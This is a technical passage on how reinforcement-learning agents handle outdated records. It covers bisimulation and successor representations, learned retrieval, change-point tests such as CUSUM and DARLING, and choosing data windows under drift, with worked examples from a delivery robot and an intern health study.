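Finding the exact distance requires comparing every pair of states under every action, which takes too much computation for images or robot positions. Later methods compare states only under the actions that one policy takes. They train an encoder so that the distance between two states' embeddings matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the embeddings of the next states. Two such methods are MICo, which samples the two next states independently, and SimSR, which measures the angle between embeddings.

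These methods did well while an agent kept collecting data but poorly on fixed datasets. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of the problem to missing transitions. For example, a dataset might contain only two transitions, both with zero reward and starting from equivalent states, with no record of what happens after either next state. An encoder could put the two starting states 9 apart and the two next states 10 apart. With γ = 0.9, this satisfies the equation exactly, because 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the training error is zero even though the distance between the starting states should be 0. Training can't correct the mistake because the dataset has no information about how far apart the next states are.

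This is a problem for anyone who discards old records after a change. The remaining records describe the current environment, but there are fewer of them, so more of their next states have no record of their own. Distances learned from them may be just as wrong as the outdated distances.

Zang and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they weighted errors unequally, so that a learned distance is penalized somewhat more for being too small than for being too large. In a deterministic environment, the extreme version of this weighting yields the largest distance over the actions in the dataset, without using actions outside it. Second, they multiplied reward differences by 1 − γ to match the range of SimSR's angle-based distance, which goes up to only 1 on their scale. Without this scaling, a distance can be as large as 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are between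 0 and 1, and SimSR failed on almost every robot dataset. On eight datasets of camera images, the two changes together raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to 4,043, compared with 3,571 for the best method without bisimulation.

Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, address a different weakness. Here the task is to estimate how good a given policy is from data that other policies collected, and the repeated value updates may grow without limit instead of settling. Their method, KROPE, scores the similarity of two state-action pairs instead of their distance:

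k = 1 − |r₁ − r₂| / (r_max − r_min) + γ · (expected similarity of the next pairs).

KROPE trains the encoder so that the dot product of two embeddings equals k. Pavse and colleagues prove that value updates converge when the embeddings meet this condition exactly, but training only approximates it. KROPE kept the error from diverging on 10 of 13 datasets, compared with 3 for the standard method on its own. A stable estimate can still be inaccurate. On data from a randomly moving HalfCheetah, KROPE had a normalised error of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the standard method.

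Zhang and colleagues change how to measure the reward difference between two states when a policy chooses among several actions. Suppose that in each state the policy picks at random between two actions, one giving a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1. Earlier methods find no difference because they compare the average rewards, which are both 0.5. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the rewards for every pair of actions across the two states and average the gaps, which gives 0.5. This detects differences that averages hide, but it also puts a state at a distance of 0.5 from itself. They also let training adjust the balance between present rewards and next states, which earlier methods fix in advance. With both changes, MICo and SimSR improved on all nine simulated control tasks, though with only three runs per task. The agents learned online, so the results provide little evidence about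 learning from fixed datasets.

The main experiments in these three papers keep the rewards and dynamics fixed after the encoder has learned its distances. KROPE does address one kind of change from the first section, since the policy it evaluates differs from the one that collected the data. The papers show that bisimulation can produce better embeddings of an unchanged environment, but they do not test how quickly those embeddings would adjust if the environment changed.

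### The successor representation

Bisimulation combines rewards and dynamics into one distance, so a change in either can make it wrong. The successor representation stores them separately. Let P be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy. The successor representation is

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of M belongs to a starting state and gives the number of times the agent can expect to visit every state from there, with later visits discounted. If r lists the reward for being in each state, the values are simply V = Mr. A row also works as an embedding, because two states with similar rows lead to similar places.

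As an example, suppose a hall has two corridors, each with an entrance, then a bend, then a room where the episode ends. The left corridor leads to room A, which holds a prize worth 10, and the right corridor leads to room B, which is empty. With γ = 0.9, the row for the left entrance has 1 for the entrance itself, 0.9 for the left bend, 0.81 for room A and 0 for everything else. The left entrance is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the right one is worth 0.

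If someone moves the prize to room B, the agent needs to change only two numbers in r. Multiplying by the old M then gives the correct values, 0 for the left entrance and 8.1 for the right, and the agent doesn't have to walk down either corridor again. If the prize instead stays in room A but the corridors swap destinations beyond their bends, the old M still predicts that the left corridor leads to room A. The agent therefore values the left entrance at 8.1 when it is worth 0. Updating r doesn't help because r was already correct. The rows of M are also wrong as embeddings, because they still represent the left entrance as similar to other routes into room A.

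An agent that updates M one step at a time may correct only part of it. If the agent starts at the left bend and ends up in room B, it can revise the row for the bend, but the row for the entrance does not change until the agent walks from the entrance to the bend again.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, ran a very similar test on people. Participants learned two sequences of three states that ended in different rewards. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, where either the rewards had been swapped or the middle states now led to the opposite ends. Without seeing the starting states again, they judged which one was better. Both changes should reverse the answer. Someone who planned each route afresh would adjust equally well to both changes, while someone who relied on stored values for the starting states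 would adjust to neither. Participants adjusted more to the swapped rewards than to the swapped routes, as the successor representation predicts. However, they did adjust somewhat to the swapped routes, which stored predictions alone can't explain. The researchers concluded that people probably combine such predictions with some fresh planning.

Changing r alone can also fall short, because M describes where the agent goes under its old policy. Suppose there is a third room beyond the left bend that the agent never enters, so its column in M is zero for both entrances. If the prize moves there, the new r gives each entrance a value of 0. This is correct for an agent that keeps its old policy, but it doesn't show that a different turn would reach the prize. After a large change in rewards, the agent may therefore need new predictions in M as well, even though the dynamics are the same.

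### Learning what to retrieve

The measures so far use a fixed rule to compute a value from neighbours. In 2022, two groups instead had a neural network learn how to use the neighbours.

In *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) added a second network that searches past episodes for the agent. In their Atari experiments, it randomly sampled 256 stretches of stored play. The current encoder processed them again from the original observations, which keeps the keys used for the search from drifting. Further networks summarised what came before and after each step. The search network then chose the ten most relevant stretches and passed the agent a summary of what followed. It learned what to look for through the agent's own training.

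Over two billion steps of play, retrieval raised the average Atari score by about 11 per cent. Learning the query seems to have mattered, because in tests on ten of the games, an agent that searched with its own state, much as in earlier episodic control, did no better than one without retrieval.

Their experiment in BabyAI, a grid world with 40 tasks such as fetching a key or going to a door, is more relevant to misleading records, because records from other tasks carry rewards for other goals and could mislead the agent. With 50,000 training episodes per task, the agent solved 32 per cent of tasks without retrieval, 48 per cent with records from the current task and 55 per cent with records from all tasks. The gain from using all tasks depended on a component that penalises the agent for relying too heavily on what it retrieves. Without this penalty, the success rate with records from all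 tasks was 47 per cent, slightly worse than with the current task alone. With four times the data, the success rate with records from all tasks was 74 per cent with the penalty and 59 per cent without it, compared with 64 per cent for records from the current task alone.

These records were irrelevant at worst. None described a door that had since moved or a key that no longer worked, and the network was trained on the same mixture of tasks it was tested on. The result supports using learned retrieval to sort through varied experience, but doesn't show whether the network can recognise an outdated record.

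Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a much larger store to search, with about 50 million positions from expert games of Go on a small board, each stored with the moves that followed and the winner. A pretrained encoder produced the keys and stayed fixed so that the agent could search the whole store quickly. A second network learned how to use the retrieved neighbours. During training, Humphreys and colleagues sometimes replaced these neighbours with those of an unrelated position, so that the network would learn not to rely on them unconditionally.

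The agent then played Pachi, a Go program whose style differed from that of the stored games. Positions in these games were much further from their nearest neighbours than positions from the original data had been. When Humphreys and colleagues added about 600,000 positions from earlier games against Pachi, the distances shrank and the agent won more often, without further training. New records can therefore affect play immediately, which is useful after a change such as a new opponent.

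The network had also come to depend on good neighbours. When Humphreys and colleagues cut the store to 1 per cent of its size, the network's predictions became worse than those of a network that never used retrieval. Searching many moves ahead made the agent's play more robust, and even with random neighbours it still played better than the agent without retrieval.

The distance to the nearest neighbour can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but not that a record is outdated. In Go, White receives extra points for moving second. If the organisers changed the number of points, a position from an old game could match the present one exactly, at a distance of 0, yet its recorded winner might be wrong under the new rule. Training with random neighbours wouldn't prepare the network for this, because it can learn to ignore neighbours that look unlike the present position, whereas the outdated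 one looks reliable.

Learning what to retrieve could protect against outdated records if the training data included such records, so that the network was penalised for relying on them, and if something distinguished them from current ones, such as a date or the version of the rules. Without such a marker, the network could at best rely a little less on all neighbours. Neither paper trained or tested a network under these conditions. The same reasoning applies to language-model agents that search saved text by similarity.

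### Repairing the measure and checking its neighbours

When only the encoder has changed, an agent can fix its memory by encoding the original observations again, but only if it kept them. Blundell and colleagues estimated that one frame takes about 28 kilobytes, and storing the frames for their experiments would have taken more than 300 gigabytes. They instead stored 64 numbers per frame, or 256 bytes at four bytes per number. The agent cannot recover the original frames from those numbers to run them through a new encoder.

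Re-encoding the whole store after every training update usually takes too much compute. Re-encoding a random sample, as Goyal and colleagues do, takes less but may miss the record the agent needs. A designer can also save the old encoder with the store and use it for new lookups. The keys and queries then stay comparable, but lookups don't benefit from what the newer encoder has learned.

When rewards or dynamics change, a distance based on them must be recomputed with data from the current environment. In the earlier case of two self-looping states, suppose the state whose reward dropped to 0 has nine old records with a reward of 1 and one new record with a reward of 0. Its average reward is 0.9, so the recomputed distance is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 1, when the true distance is 10. The agent would still treat the two states as close neighbours. It therefore has to down-weight or exclude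 outdated records before recomputing distances. With a successor representation, a change in rewards requires new values only for the affected entries of r, but a change in dynamics requires new transitions along every affected route.

Whatever the similarity measure, an agent can check its predictions by saving, each time it acts, the predicted return, the neighbours used to predict it and the return it then receives. If predictions of 10 are repeatedly followed by returns of about 2, something is outdated. Smaller gaps take longer to detect. If returns have a standard deviation of 4, the agent needs about 16 of them before a gap of 2 reaches two standard errors. Formal tests for change, covered in the next section, can do better than this rule of thumb. The agent should compare predicted and received returns separately for each group of similar situations, because an overrated action may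 cancel out an underrated one across the whole store.

Re-encoding the records can help find the cause of a gap between stored returns and new outcomes. If different neighbours then come up and their returns match the new outcomes, the keys had drifted and the records are still usable. If the same neighbours come up and their returns are still wrong, either the records are outdated or the measure treats different situations as alike. Looking at the new outcomes one by one can help tell which. If they split into two groups, such as red doors that give a reward and blue doors that don't, the measure is missing a distinction that now matters.

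These checks cover only the actions that the agent takes, so they can miss an action that has improved, like the repaired shortcut that the delivery robot never tried again. Blundell and colleagues had their agent act at random once in every 200 steps. Their mazes had eight actions, so the agent would try any particular action at random about once in 1,600 steps, and almost never in the one place where that action had become worthwhile.

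## Testing whether old records still describe the environment

The easiest way to check a record is usually to try the recorded action again. If the record describes something that always happens, such as the Export button appearing in the File menu, one check is enough. When outcomes vary, the agent has to judge whether the new outcomes differ from the recorded ones by more than chance would explain.

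### How many fresh trials are enough

Suppose the delivery robot's records give the shortcut a success rate of 90 per cent, and it now succeeds in 4 of 10 fresh trials. If the old rate still held, the probability of exactly k successes would be

C(10, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. For k = 4 this is 210 × 0.6561 × 0.000001, or about 0.00014. Adding the probabilities of three, two, one and no successes gives about 0.00015, so luck is a very poor explanation. The ten trials cost the robot about 30 in lost reward. The robot that kept pooling its records needed some 500 trips to change its mind, which cost about 1,500.

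Small changes are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose the robot raises an alarm at six or fewer successes in ten. The test's false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, is 1.3 per cent. Its power, the chance of catching a given change, is 95 per cent if the success rate has fallen to 40 per cent, but only 5 per cent if it has fallen to 85 per cent.

The number of trials needed to detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

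n = [ (1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

The observed success rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of trials. Setting alarm thresholds 1.96 standard errors above and below the old rate gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. For 80 per cent of results to cross a threshold, the new rate must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent therefore takes ((0.588 + 0.301) / 0.05)², or about 316 trials. A one-sided test for falls can use 1.645 instead of 1.96 and needs about 252. Both figures assume that the old rate is known exactly. If it is estimated from 900 attempts, the two-sided test needs about 540 trials instead of 316.

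The robot has little reason to run so many trials, because at 85 per cent the shortcut is worth 8.5, still more than the road's 7. Only a drop below 70 per cent changes the right choice. With 20 trials and an alarm at 15 or fewer successes, the false-alarm rate is about 4 per cent, and the robot detects a drop to 65 per cent about 88 per cent of the time. It makes sense to run just enough trials to reliably detect the smallest change that would alter a decision.

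These calculations assume independent trials. Ten attempts during one storm mostly measure the storm.

### Dating the last change from stored data

When a study has ended or the actions are medical treatments, it may be impossible to run new trials, but a designer can still compare older and newer parts of the stored data. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes model-based tests from model-free ones. A model-based test looks for changes in the dynamics or rewards themselves. The test by Li and colleagues is model-free because it looks for changes in the optimal Q-function.

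1. Take a window that covers the most recent part of every subject's data.
2. Pick a candidate date inside the window. Fit one Q-function to the data before it and another to the data after it, using fitted Q-iteration.
3. Measure the gap between the two functions, either as an average over the recorded states and actions or as the largest gap anywhere. A third version divides each gap by its standard error before taking the largest.
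4. Multiply the gap by √(share of the window before the date × share after it). This weight is 0.5 in the middle and 0.3 when one side has a tenth of the window, so noisy fits to short stretches count for less.
5. Repeat for every candidate date, leaving out those close to either end, and keep the largest weighted gap.
6. Compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the Q-function never changed.

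The p-value comes from a multiplier bootstrap, which uses temporal-difference (TD) errors. A record's TD error is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the Q-value of the recorded action. If nothing has changed and the Q-function is right, these errors average zero, and any gap between the two fits comes from random variation in the errors. The bootstrap multiplies each TD error by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and calculates the gap that the altered errors would produce. Li and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that give a larger gap than the real data.

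One method finds the most recent change point by testing a short window of recent data and extending it backwards until the test detects a change. It then trains only on the longest window that passed, or on all the data if every window passes.

The test assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that all subjects change at the same time. The behaviour policy may vary over time, but it must depend only on the current state. In every state, the best action must also beat the second best by some minimum margin. That is a strong requirement for phone messages, which may make no difference to an intern who is already on her feet all day. Li and colleagues suggest that splitting the data could fix the test in such cases, though it would lose some power.

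Their first simulations used 25 or 100 subjects, each with 100 time steps and a change at step 50. The false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent. Power rose with the number of subjects and with the amount of old data in the window, and abrupt changes were easier to detect than gradual ones. Policies trained on data after the estimated change point earned much more reward than policies trained on all the data, and about as much as policies trained with the true change point.

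In a second simulation, designed to resemble the intern study, the test raised too many false alarms when the window began exactly at the change, because the subjects' states took a few steps to settle into their new pattern. The search therefore usually placed the change about five steps late and discarded some valid data.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to 26 weeks of real data from the Intern Health Study. They trained policies on the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how many steps interns would walk under each policy. In their introduction, they report a benefit of about 100 extra steps a day on average in some specialties, but the detailed results vary a great deal.

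| Specialty | Interns | Result of the search | Steps a day, compared with training on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | Train on the last 6 weeks | 129 to 168 more |
| Pediatrics | 211 | Train on the last 5 weeks | 42 to 112 fewer |
| Family practice | 125 | No change found | No difference |

The ranges cover discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95. Averaged over all 477 interns, the gain is about 19 steps a day at 0.9 and less than one at 0.95. No intern followed any of these policies, so the figures are estimates from data the study collected under its own random schedule.

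In pediatrics, the p-values fell and then rose again as the window grew. Li and colleagues infer that there were at least two changes and that the later one largely undid the earlier one, making old records accurate again. The search stopped before reaching those records. A method that finds every change point would at least show which older stretches to compare with the present. In *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering*, Banerjee, Lei and Mehrotra (2026) present such a method for sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. They prove that its accuracy improves with more data at essentially the best rate known for independent observations.

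### When subjects change at different times

Li and colleagues analysed each specialty separately because interns in different specialties might change at different times. Often nobody knows the right groups in advance. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) estimates the groups and the dates of change together.

One of their simulations shows why doing either alone can fail. It follows two groups of 25 subjects for 50 time steps. An action multiplies the effect of the current state on the next one by either 0.5 or −0.5. In one group, the multiplier switches from −0.5 to 0.5 at step 35. In the other, it switches from 0.5 to −0.5 at step 15. Both groups have an average multiplier of −0.2 over the full period, so sorting subjects by their whole histories would show little difference between them. But after step 35 the groups respond in opposite ways, so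 a single policy can't suit both.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the date of the last change and uses only the data after it. It fits a model of the dynamics to each group and assigns each subject to the group whose model makes that subject's transitions most probable. Within each group, it then compares one model for a whole window with separate models for the parts before and after a candidate date. It extends the window backwards until the two models fit much better than one, which indicates that the group has changed. It then updates the date of the last change and sorts the subjects again.

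Hu and colleagues run this with several starting dates and several numbers of groups. They choose the result with the best fit after subtracting K · log N, where K is the number of groups and N the number of subjects. Without this penalty, adding groups would almost always seem to help.

A starting window that is too long does more harm than one that is too short, because it mixes old and new dynamics. The guarantees therefore hold only if the starting dates are not far before the true change, while a short window only has to contain enough data.

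Grouping also makes smaller changes detectable. The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of records, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred subjects who change together, it is therefore possible to detect a change about a tenth as large as with one subject. But sorting subjects into groups requires a long history for each one. If the histories are short, some subjects end up in the wrong group no matter how many others there are.

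In the two-group simulation, the resulting policies earned about as much as policies trained with the true groups and dates. Policies that ignored the groups, the changes or both earned much less. When Hu and colleagues gave the groups different dynamics but the same best policy, pooling all the data worked best, and their method came close. The test of dynamics still separates such groups, although doing so has no benefit.

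In a simulation of three groups of 50 interns over 26 weeks, the algorithm usually recovered the groups and dates of change exactly when messages had strong effects. With weak effects, the average dating error was close to 20 per cent of the time since the last change, and agreement between estimated and true groups was only slightly above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

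### What to monitor while the agent acts

For an agent that is still acting, the simplest sign that the environment has changed is a change in its average reward. Researchers have used this signal to detect changes in traffic control, according to *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But if the agent is still learning, changes in its policy also change its rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this problem by keeping the agent fixed, so a lasting fall in reward suggests that the environment has changed.

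A more specific test measures prediction error. The agent trains a model on old records to predict the reward or next state from the current state and action, then measures how far off the model is on new records. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) uses the absolute difference between the latest reward and a linear regression's prediction. In its simulations, the test's false-alarm rate stayed within its intended limit even when the algorithm chose actions in response to earlier rewards, which makes many standard tests invalid.

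Errors in predicting the next state can reveal changes that don't affect value, whereas TD errors stay the same if the new next state is worth as much as the old one. If the average TD error is zero for every state and action, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for the current environment, so its values are still right. TD errors also help locate a change. With the robot's values from before the flood, the average TD error on the shortcut is now 4 − 9 = −5. At the depot, it is still zero because the stored value of going to the junction still matches the junction's stored value, though both are now too high.

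Both kinds of error can cause a false alarm if the old model or Q-function was already inaccurate in some states. Suppose the TD error averages −1 in one half of the states and 1 in the other. The overall average is 0 when the agent visits both halves equally often, but it falls to −0.6 if a new policy spends 80 per cent of its time in the first half, even though the environment hasn't changed. Comparing errors within groups of similar states and actions avoids most of these false alarms.

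A two-sample classifier predicts from a record's contents whether the record comes from the old or the new period. If it does better than chance on held-out records, the two periods differ in some way. The classifier doesn't need a Q-function, but its result depends heavily on its inputs.

Suppose the intern study used to send messages on half of all days and now sends them on a tenth, with no other change. A classifier then has to label 1,000 records from each period as old or new, using only their states and actions. If it labels every record with a message as old and every other record as new, it gets 500 old records and 900 new ones right, or 70 per cent of the 2,000. Random guessing would get 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The classifier scores far above chance only because messages are now sent less often, and the old records still correctly describe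 what a message does.

Adding the reward and next state to the inputs doesn't help, because the classifier can still use the action to tell old records from new ones. A classifier given only states and actions can also miss a real change. If messages stop working but the schedule stays the same, it may detect nothing until the interns' states begin to shift.

A test for outdated records has to compare outcomes that follow the same state and action. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) do this by fitting a regression with a confidence band to each dataset. Their test reports a change wherever the two bands don't overlap, so it also shows which situations have changed. In simulations with 100 points per dataset, it kept to its intended false-alarm rate. But the bands with a mathematical guarantee were too wide for the test to detect much, so Massiani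 and colleagues used narrower bootstrap bands without that guarantee. Another approach trains two classifiers, one with the next state as an input and one without, and is covered with the methods for filtering old data.

| Signal | What it detects | Typical false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Changes that affect what the agent earns | The policy or the mix of states changed | Gains and losses that cancel |
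| Prediction error | Changes in rewards or dynamics | The agent moved to states where the model was always poor | Changes in actions the agent no longer takes |
| TD error | Changes that make the Q-function wrong | The agent moved to states where the Q-function was always poor | Changes in actions the agent no longer takes |
| Classifier on states and actions | Changes in the states visited or the actions chosen | The behaviour policy changed | Changes in what follows an action |

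### Missed changes and false alarms

A test that compares only neighbouring periods can miss gradual drift. Suppose the shortcut's success rate falls by one percentage point every 100 attempts. Two neighbouring blocks of 100 attempts differ by one point, with a standard error of about four, so the comparison can't distinguish the decline from chance. Yet after 2,000 attempts, the rate has fallen 20 points to 70 per cent. A robot that keeps its first 100 attempts as a fixed reference would see a gap of about two standard errors after roughly 1,000 attempts.

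Changes in rarely visited states are hard to detect in an overall average. If there are 100 equally common states, rewards have a standard deviation of 4, and the reward in one state falls by 10, the overall average falls by only 0.1. Detecting that drop takes about 12,500 records at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Testing each state separately takes only about 300 records, or three visits to the affected state, even with a threshold strict enough to allow for 100 tests. Similarly, when two functions differed only in a region with few samples, Massiani and colleagues' test detected the difference more often than an established test that combines all the data into one number.

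A test cannot detect a change without any samples, as when the robot never retries the repaired shortcut. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) distinguishes this lack of information from low statistical power, which more data would fix, and uses the distinction to argue for deliberate interventions.

In *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random at regular intervals. It uses the results only to test whether the average reward or next-state probabilities have changed for any state and action at any step of the episode. If any test raises an alarm, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again.

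The guarantees require that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability and that changes are far enough apart. Even then, detection can be slow. Suppose one episode in 20 is a probe, a probe reaches a given state 5 per cent of the time, and the agent has four actions. Ten trials of one action in that state would take about 10 × 20 × 20 × 4 = 16,000 episodes.

In simulations of 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than every method that Gerogiannis and colleagues compared it with when changes were abrupt, and it also did well under gradual drift. The underlying learning algorithm, rather than change detection, may account for part of this advantage. With their formula, a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode would initially be probed about once every 2,600 episodes. In the hardest setting, the environment changed every 76 episodes on average, so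 in a task of that size most changes would be followed by another before the next probe. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the conditions for their guarantees.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely, and each one may lead someone to throw away valid data. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day for 30 days, has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The backward search of Li and colleagues also runs several tests, but their windows overlap, so the risk grows more slowly.

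Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) studies tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm in systems with finitely many states. Many older methods assume independent observations, but successive states in reinforcement learning depend on one another. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives a method that doesn't need this assumption. Its worked example is a two-state system whose transition probabilities change.

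Reducing false alarms usually slows detection. CUSUM, a standard method from the 1950s, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. To detect a fall in its success rate from 90 to 40 per cent, the robot adds ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 for each failure and subtracts ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 for each success, but never lets the total go below zero. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 attempts apart, and it detects the fall after roughly nine attempts. Raising the threshold to 9.2 increases the average gap between false alarms to at least 10,000 attempts and adds only about three attempts to the delay. A fall from 90 to 85 per cent takes around 500 attempts to detect with a threshold of 6.9 and the added and subtracted amounts recalculated for the smaller change.

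This version of CUSUM needs the probability of each outcome before and after the change, which is hard to calculate for camera images or robot positions. *Conditional Score Learning for Quickest Change Detection in Markov Transition Kernels* (Chen, Banerjee and Tarokh, 2025) instead uses pairs of successive states to learn how the log-probability of the next state varies, then adds up differences calculated from the result. It proves that the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the threshold, and gives upper bounds on the detection delay.

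A test that almost never raises an alarm is of little use, even if it is guaranteed to avoid false alarms. Gerogiannis and colleagues examined MASTER, an earlier method that restarts learning when results fall outside the theoretical bounds for an unchanging environment. They calculated that its test would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could detect anything.

An alarm also comes after the change that triggered it. The attempts recorded in between describe the new environment, so an agent that discards everything from before the alarm loses them when it has little other valid data. If the agent keeps its recent records, it can estimate when the change happened, as Li and colleagues do, and train on everything since then.

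## Choosing how much old data to use

Training on everything since the last change works well if the environment stays constant between changes. But many environments change gradually, so no single date separates accurate records from outdated ones. Older records are slightly less accurate than newer ones, but including them in an average still reduces random error, so the designer has to decide how far back to go.

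### The error of an average

Suppose the intern study measures how much each message changes an intern's mood score. Individual results have a standard deviation σ of 1 point, m = 100 results arrive each week, and the average effect falls by δ = 0.02 points a week. The study estimates this week's effect by averaging all results from the last w weeks.

If the results are independent, their average has a variance of σ²/(mw), which shrinks as the window grows. But results from i weeks ago are too high by iδ on average. Over the whole window, this adds a bias of

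δ · (0 + 1 + … + (w − 1)) / w = δ(w − 1)/2.

The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

error = σ²/(mw) + δ²(w − 1)²/4.

| Weeks in the window | Variance | Squared bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0034 |
| 8 | 0.0013 | 0.0049 | 0.0062 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0361 | 0.0366 |

Four weeks is the best choice here. Twenty weeks of data give a worse estimate than one week, despite containing twenty times as many results.

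Setting the derivative of the error to zero shows that the best window satisfies w²(w − 1) = 2σ²/(mδ²). In this example the right-hand side is 50, so w ≈ 4 weeks. If the drift were half as fast, the best window would be about six weeks. If only one result arrived per week, it would be about 17 weeks. The best window therefore differs between common and rare situations within the same store, so a single cut-off date for all records may keep too much old data on ordinary weekdays and too little on night shifts.

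*When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) derives the same bias as an upper limit for recommender systems. The limit holds whenever a policy's value changes by at most a fixed amount per step. The bias reaches it only if the value keeps moving in one direction, because increases and decreases partly cancel. For an average over the entire history, the limit grows with every new record.

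### Windows, decay and restarts

A sliding window gives every record inside it the same weight and drops the rest. Exponential decay multiplies a record's weight by α for each week of age, where α is between 0 and 1. According to the formulas of Jagerman and colleagues, decay has a long-run bias of δα/(1 − α) under steady drift, and its variance is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of one week's average. With α = 0.6, the bias is 0.03 and the variance is a quarter of one week's, the same as for the four-week window. Setting α = (w − 1)/(w + 1) matches the bias and variance of any window of w weeks, so under steady drift it makes no difference which method the designer uses.

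They do differ after a sudden change. The table shows how much of the old level's error is left in each estimate.

| Weeks of data since the change | Four-week window | Decay with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 6 | 0% | 5% |

Decay corrects more of the error at first, but the window removes all of it after four weeks.

Restarting means keeping all records until a test detects a change, then dropping those from before the change. This suits an environment with rare, sudden changes. After 20 stable weeks, a restarting agent's average has a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0025 for the other two methods. After a change, the agent's estimate has no bias once the agent has detected the change and dated it correctly. However, the test can miss slow drift while the bias grows.

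*Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), an overview of learning from changing data, recommends windows for sudden changes. For gradual or recurring changes, it prefers selecting training examples individually, whatever their date. Jagerman and colleagues designed their window and decay methods for gradual change, but found that both also beat the ordinary average under sudden change. A short window can handle both sudden and gradual change, but it can't use older records when earlier conditions recur, such as last winter's records when winter returns.

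In practice, nobody knows the drift rate in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) found that the best window was long for unchanging data, medium for data on scientific papers and short for Dubai house prices. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, use the data to choose the window length. For each candidate window, their method finds the decision that works best on the data inside it. The window passes if, on the data of every shorter window, this decision does almost as well as the shorter window's own best decision. The method uses the longest window that passes. When the decision is an average, a window fails if its average is too far from the average of any shorter window.

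Huang and Wang applied this to emergency visits in New York City, where a hospital has to decide each week how many nurses to schedule. Blindly using data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. Their method cut costs by 64 per cent compared with the worst alternative, but by only 3 per cent compared with the best. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that an algorithm can choose a window without knowing the drift and still come within a constant factor of the best error bound for any window.

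To save memory, the efficient version of Huang and Wang's method deletes all data from before the chosen window. That loses useful data if old conditions return, as they seem to have done among the pediatrics interns. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) instead treats the logged data as a series of stable stretches, each governed by a hidden condition, and learns a policy for each condition. The agent can then reuse a policy when its condition recurs.

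### Recomputing rewards

Windows and decay reduce the weight of a whole record, even if only one part of it is wrong. When only the rewards have changed and the designers know the new reward function r_new, they can apply it to every old transition. The target in fitted Q-iteration becomes

r_new(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The stored next state still shows what tends to follow the action, so this target is as good as one from a new transition. The designer can then use all the stored data, however old it is.

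Before the flood, the delivery robot succeeded in 810 of 900 attempts at the shortcut. If the company lowers the reward for a successful trip from 10 to 7, the shortcut is still worth 9 according to the stored rewards, so the robot prefers it to the road, which is worth 7. Recomputing the stored rewards lowers the shortcut's value to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot takes the road. This estimate has a standard error of 0.07 because it uses all 900 attempts. Ten new attempts alone would give a standard error of about 0.66, nearly as large as the 0.7 difference between the two routes.

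This works only if the records contain everything the new reward depends on. If the company starts charging for electricity but the robot never logged its battery level, the electricity charge can't be calculated for the old data. An episodic memory that kept only total returns has the same problem, because nobody can split the total into steps and recompute the reward for each one.

Recomputing the rewards, even perfectly, cannot fill gaps in the data. The old policy was optimised for the old rewards, so it may have rarely visited the places that are valuable now. Recomputing also doesn't help if the dynamics have changed. After the flood, the 900 old attempts would still show a success rate of 90 per cent.

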